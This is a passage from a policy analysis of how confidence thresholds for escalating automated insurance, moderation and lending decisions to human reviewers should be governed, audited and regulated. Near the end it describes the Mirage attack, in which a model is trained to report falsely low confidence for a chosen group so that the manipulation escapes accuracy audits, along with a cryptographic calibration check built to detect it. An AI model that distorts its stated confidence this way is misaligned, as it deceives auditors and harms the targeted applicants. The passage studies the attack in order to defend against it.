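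Audits that only measure errors face the same pressure. When the threshold is honest, the insurer's monthly audits cost four times what they save, and they look more wasteful as the threshold improves. They become valuable when the threshold slips, but an insurer that has cancelled them won't know when that happens.

An insurer can make its commitment to an audit rate harder to break by fixing the rate for a year, publishing it, or promising it in a contract. Picard suggested that insurers have a shared agency pay for audits, so that an insurer no longer saves money by approving a claim without investigating it.

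## Who should be allowed to move the threshold, and on what terms?

An audit can show that a threshold has slipped, but someone with authority then has to put it back. In many organisations, the manager who controls the threshold also gets credit for the savings when it moves. The main remedies try to separate control of the threshold from credit for the savings, though most of them are based on theory rather than trials. Most laws require a human somewhere in the process but don't regulate the threshold.

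### Permission and a record

A sensible starting rule is that nobody may move the threshold alone in the direction that benefits them. For a customer service team with a containment target, that direction is toward fewer escalations. For a Medicare Advantage insurer it may be toward more, because sending more requests to reviewers produces more refusals. A rule that only restricts reducing escalations would miss the insurer. Changes in the other direction can take effect immediately, so a customer service team that discovers a fault can escalate more cases right away.

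Waiting for permission costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. For the example insurer with 10,000 claims a month, delaying the better model by a month would cost $4,000, while letting the threshold fall to 0.60 would cost $70,000. If the approver can tell these two kinds of change apart, a month's delay saves more than it costs when more than about 5% of proposed changes are as bad as the drop to 0.60.

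Each change should also have a dated record of the old and new thresholds, the assumed costs of reviews and errors, the error rate near the threshold, the person who approved the change and, if the change is temporary, its end date. New models and prompts need records too, since they can also move the effective threshold. Keeping these records takes little effort and makes it harder to change the threshold unnoticed, but the proposal has not been trialled, and records alone do not ensure that the decisions are good.

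### Who pays for reviews and errors

The insurer's claims department saves $20 whenever it skips a review. A separate review budget removes that temptation, because the department can't keep the money. But if the department pays for errors but not for reviews, it will want to escalate all 10,000 claims, at a cost of $200,000 a month instead of $80,000. The office that holds the budget should therefore set the threshold and count each review as a $20 cost. If the insurer later cuts the budget to 1,000 reviews a month, the threshold will have to fall to 0.70 and total costs will rise by $20,000, but it will be clear who made that decision.

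The support for this is theoretical, like Picard's proposal for a shared agency that pays for insurers' audits. It also doesn't solve the problem at an insurer like CVS, where refusals save far more than reviews cost. Such an insurer has to keep those savings out of managers' and reviewers' targets as well.

Charging the operator for errors addresses the harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, claimants bear $160 of the $200 cost of each error. Outside auditors who check 300 of the 8,000 automated claims see 3.75% of them, so they would have to charge $160/0.0375, or about $4,270, for each error they find. At the honest threshold, they would find about 7.5 errors a month and charge $32,000, which equals the claimants' losses.

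This is standard economics, but it works only if the insurer loses the money and doesn't choose the sample. It also depends on the $160 figure, which the insurer and its claimants would surely dispute, though a rough figure is still better than leaving out the claimants' losses.

### What counts as a justified escalation?

Organisations should not penalise staff or systems for a justified escalation. An escalation should count as justified if the claim was below the threshold when it arrived, even if the examiner later agrees with the system's suggestion. At the honest threshold, the insurer escalates 1,000 claims at 0.80 confidence and 1,000 at 0.65. Examiners will agree with the system on 1,450 of these, so almost three-quarters of the escalations will look unnecessary in hindsight, even though every one was worth its cost.

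In the closest experimental evidence, from Terven and colleagues, language models scored better when training penalised mistakes. That supports the principle, but employees differ from models and may worry more about a manager's opinion than about a formula.

Vendor contracts can apply the same principle. Suppose a vendor earns $0.99 for each contact its AI keeps and nothing for a handover, and the buyer wants a threshold of 0.90. If the buyer audits a random 5% of the kept contacts, it should charge the vendor $198 for each wrong answer it finds. At a confidence of 0.90, the vendor's expected charge is then 0.10 × 0.05 × $198 = $0.99, which equals what it earns for keeping the contact. Below 0.90, the vendor does better by handing over.

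Paying the vendor $0.50 per handover lowers the charge for errors to $98. But if a handover pays the full $0.99, even a tiny charge gives the vendor a reason to hand over every contact it has any doubt about. Zendesk's check on whether its AI solved the problem is a step towards paying for verified outcomes, though it relies only on the text of the conversation. There is more evidence that ordinary pay-per-resolution contracts create the wrong incentive than that this kind of contract fixes it.

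### State laws on health insurers

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which the governor signed in September 2024, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. In effect, no case can qualify for automatic refusal on those grounds, but the insurer is still free to set the threshold for automatic approval.

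The rule costs little where wrongful refusals do a lot of harm. In the earlier example, where a wrongful refusal cost $1,000, the cost rule already allowed hardly any automatic refusals, and sending those few claims to a person adds at most $20 each.

California also requires the reviewing doctor to consider each patient's circumstances, which a doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds has not done. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment. But it sets no minimum review time and requires no count of how often reviewers overrule the software, so a regulator would have to look for batches of rushed refusals. The state can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its accuracy.

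Other states have followed. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven that passed laws on insurers' AI in 2026 and puts the total at more than a dozen. The wording differs in ways that matter:

- Nebraska prohibits using AI output as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer could argue that a quick signature meets this standard.
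- From January 2027, Utah will require reviewers to use their own medical judgement, which is harder to satisfy with a signature but also harder to check.
- Indiana's law also covers the other side of the transaction. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, report that healthcare providers there may not use AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them.
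- Colorado will require periodic accuracy audits from January 2027. These could reveal a bad threshold if they include cases near the line.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) comes closer to a public record of changes. It requires insurers to post any change to which services need prior authorization in one place on their websites, and to report the percentage of refusals that AI "aided". But the posted changes concern whole categories of treatment, so an insurer could change its model's confidence threshold without posting anything. Insurers may also disagree about whether software that only sorted a request aided the refusal.

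Independent reviewers in Washington can overrule an insurer's medical standards and may alert the insurance commissioner to a pattern of bad conduct. The insurer has to pay for the review, so it bears a little more of the cost of a dispute, but only when a patient pursues one.

### An alarm for rising refusals

The Maryland General Assembly's *Emergency Room Services and Post–Acute Care* (2026) sets out a 2025 rule that requires insurers to explain rising refusals. If an insurer's refusals for a type of service grow by 10% in a year or 25% in three years, it must describe any changes in its medical management that contributed and what it did to find the cause. Insurers also report every quarter whether they used AI or other software in making refusals.

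The Senate figures show how such an alarm would work. Maryland's rule doesn't cover Medicare Advantage, but multiplying each insurer's requests for skilled nursing by its denial rate gives these national totals:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, refusals | 3,000 | 8,100 | 18,500 | 34,400 |
| UnitedHealthcare, denial rate | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| CVS, refusals | 22,000 | 24,800 | 29,000 | 37,400 |
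| CVS, denial rate | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

An alarm based on the number of refusals would have gone off for both companies every year. One based on the denial rate would have caught UnitedHealthcare but mostly missed CVS, which refused more care by reviewing more requests. But membership growth can also set off an alarm based on the number of refusals, and an insurer that is losing members can become stricter without triggering it, so regulators should watch both figures.

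The law requires an explanation but doesn't stop an insurer from changing its threshold, and it doesn't cover mistaken approvals. In 2026 Maryland added the power to examine insurers that show a pattern of refusing emergency department claims, and to send those decisions to independent reviewers at the insurer's expense. A separate proposal that BillTrack50 summarises would set a trigger based on how many of one AI tool's refusals lead to grievances, which would miss harm to patients who never complain.

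These laws also have limited reach. State insurance rules generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, and Illinois's law excludes health plans that employers fund themselves. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks to override most state AI regulation, as KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance* reports. The order proposes withholding federal money or suing states, according to PYMNTS. States still passed the 2026 laws after it was signed.

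### Medicare's rules

Medicare Advantage insurers may use algorithms, but they must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Guidance from February 2024 allows them to use AI to help predict how long a patient will need care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected that the guidance doesn't explain how to stop the prediction from influencing the decision. Reviewers for at least one insurer it investigated could see such predictions in the claim file. An insurer could hide the prediction until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, but the guidance doesn't require this.

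The federal government has since added little. Patil and Graham explain in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that the April 2025 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare Advantage, left out proposed limits on AI in prior authorization. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) describes the following year's rule as broadly deregulatory, with lighter documentation and reporting duties.

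The subcommittee recommended that CMS do three things: collect prior authorization data for each type of service, audit insurers whose denial rates jump, and require insurers' internal committees to prevent software from unduly influencing reviewers. It suggested that a fixed yearly increase in denial rates trigger an audit, and that more physicians be assigned to check the denials. The audits could expose a bad threshold, but none of the recommendations would set one.

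CMS has acted on the recommendation about data. *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025) announced a voluntary pilot for 2026, with the first data due late that year, and said CMS expected to include all plans in 2027. Each record will show the service, the diagnosis, the outcome and whether an outside company took part.

The field for the reviewer's qualifications could help to detect poor reviews. An insurer must fill it in whenever its first look at a request suggests a refusal on medical grounds, even if the reviewer then approves the request. CMS could use this to estimate, for each service, how often reviewers approve requests that the insurer expected to refuse. If they almost never do, either the first look is very accurate or the reviewers are signing refusals without checking them. An audit of a few hundred cases could show which.

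The records for these first decisions have no field for AI use or for how long the reviewer spent. The decision time is when the insurer finished notifying people, so a batch of refusals signed within seconds wouldn't stand out. CMS earlier rejected a request to make insurers report their AI tools, saying the benefit didn't justify the work. Outsiders may not see the new data, because CMS has promised only to "consider ways to publicize" it.

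Medicare is also testing AI in its traditional programme. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026 and requires prior review of selected treatments, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Private companies use AI to assess requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality measures.

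This payment method lets the vendor profit from refusals. Suppose a refusal saves $5,000, the vendor receives 10% and a review costs it $50. The vendor then gains from sending a request to a clinician whenever the chance of refusal is above 10%. It also loses no money when a patient wrongly goes without treatment, unless the quality adjustment picks it up, and this omission matters more than the size of the share, which is invented here. WISeR requires a human reviewer but pays the reviewer's employer for refusals. Paying per correct decision would be safer, with independent clinicians checking a random sample of both approvals and refusals.

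### Europe's rules

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from deciding complaints about moderation solely by automated means, and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Small companies are exempt. However, the article doesn't restrict the confidence threshold that platforms set for software to remove the original post.

The Act also requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language and pay for independent audits every year. This is more than most American laws require, but a platform can comply by reporting an average, which, like Meta's 90%, doesn't show how accurate the system is near the threshold.

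The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These rules address empty reviews better than merely requiring a signature, but they don't specify which cases a person should see.

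The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risk for life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits. It doesn't include ordinary customer service or content moderation, and it doesn't specifically mention private insurance claims. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list.

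Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or a person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, however confident the system is. A Spanish law of December 2025 also requires large companies to let customers speak to a person when they call.

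A right to reach a person helps when the system is confidently wrong, because the customer can escalate a case that the threshold would let through. But the customer has to notice the mistake and have time to pursue it, and the right does little about wrongful approvals.

### How could an outsider check?

Publishing a threshold isn't enough, as the mismatches between Bluesky's published rules and its actual labels show. An outsider needs to know that the stated confidence is accurate and that the system uses it. A regulator with the right to inspect the software, as in California, can run its own test cases and compare the results with the company's records. It can also choose a random sample of automated decisions near the threshold for independent review.

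*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for cases where a company refuses to show its model to anyone. The concern is that a lender could make its model seem unsure about applicants it wants to avoid. The lender would never refuse them openly, but would send them into a slow and demanding review until they gave up.

An attack called Mirage trains a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still usually giving the right answer. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability. For the chosen group, Mirage instead trains it to spread its probabilities almost evenly, with slightly more on the right answer. In a test on loan repayment, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The target confidence for them was about 60%, but the model was still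 right about 94% of the time. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have detected the problem.

The manipulation shows up in the model's calibration. Confidential Guardian sorts test cases into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. In the loan test, the two differed by 11 percentage points in the band that Mirage targeted. The check can also catch an overconfident model.

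The difficulty is doing this without seeing the model. The method relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It works as follows:

1. The company commits to its model cryptographically, which is like sealing it in an envelope. It can't switch to another model during the check.
2. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers.
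3. The company runs the model on them and proves that the committed model produced each result.
4. The calculation sorts the results into bands and adds up the confidence and correct answers in each, while keeping the totals hidden.
5. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every band is below an agreed limit.

Proving that the company ran its model correctly would not be enough without the calibration check, because the model itself could be built to give misleading confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues prove that somebody can always build a network that reports altered confidence in a chosen region and behaves normally everywhere else.

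### What the proof leaves out

The check can miss a small targeted group because each confidence band mixes different kinds of case. Suppose the insurer's system reports 0.80 confidence on 1,000 ordinary claims and is right on 80% of them. The insurer then makes it report 0.80 on 500 claims from a clinic it dislikes, although the system is right on 98% of those. Accuracy in the band rises to 86%, six points above the reported confidence, so the system fails if the limit is five. With only 300 such claims, the gap is about four points and the system passes. Checking the clinic's claims separately would reveal an 18-point gap, but the auditor would first have to suspect that the clinic was a target.

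The test cases must also include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more of them from the test data, the attack became harder to detect. If the company supplies the data, the auditor has to trust that the sample is representative. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

More importantly for escalation, the protocol doesn't verify the threshold. A perfectly calibrated system passes whether the insurer sets its threshold at 0.90 or 0.50. The protocol also can't show whether the assumed costs are fair, whether reviewers do their job or how long an escalated applicant waits. For a live decision, the company would also have to prove that the audited model produced the score. In principle, similar cryptography could prove that the system compared that score with a threshold the company had committed to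 in advance, but this would extend the method.

Computing time also limits the method's use. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application, so 1,000 cases would take seven minutes. For a much larger model that estimates age from photographs, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per picture, or almost four days for 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test large language models, which are far bigger. The method is a working prototype for small models, and a regulator with a right of inspection can do most of the same checks with less computation.

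### Cost, rigid rules and disclosure

Insurers can reasonably object to the cost of complying with more than a dozen different state laws. Recording threshold changes is inexpensive, but every new report takes staff time that could go to reviewing claims. Regulators should therefore ask for the few figures that reveal a bad threshold. The error rate among automated cases near the threshold is more useful than a long description of the software, which is in turn more useful than an annual certificate that the insurer monitors its AI.

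Rigid rules can also block improvements. If a law capped the insurer's automation at 80% of claims, the better model from the earlier example would cost $80,000 a month instead of $76,000, so the insurer would gain nothing from it. A legal minimum for stated confidence would be worse, because one model's 0.60 can be as reliable as another's 0.80. A limit on the error rate near the threshold avoids both problems and lets the threshold fall when the model improves.

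Requiring a human for every medical refusal is rigid too, but wrongful refusals are serious enough to justify it for now. Before relaxing the rule, lawmakers will need evidence that software has become more reliable than clinicians at these decisions. Utah has a way to collect such evidence for other uses of AI. In a supervised pilot, the state lets AI renew certain routine prescriptions without a human decision and evaluates the results. A similar trial for refusals would need independent review of every case at the start and an easy way for patients to get treatment while they dispute a decision.

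Disclosure may help people game the system. Washington's public list of changes tells clinics which treatments have just become subject to review, and a clinic could then bill under a different code. Patients and honest doctors need that list, so the insurer should verify the codes instead of hiding the rules. But an insurer can keep the exact confidence threshold private by sharing it only with a regulator and publishing the error rate for cases near it. The public can then judge the threshold without learning where it is.
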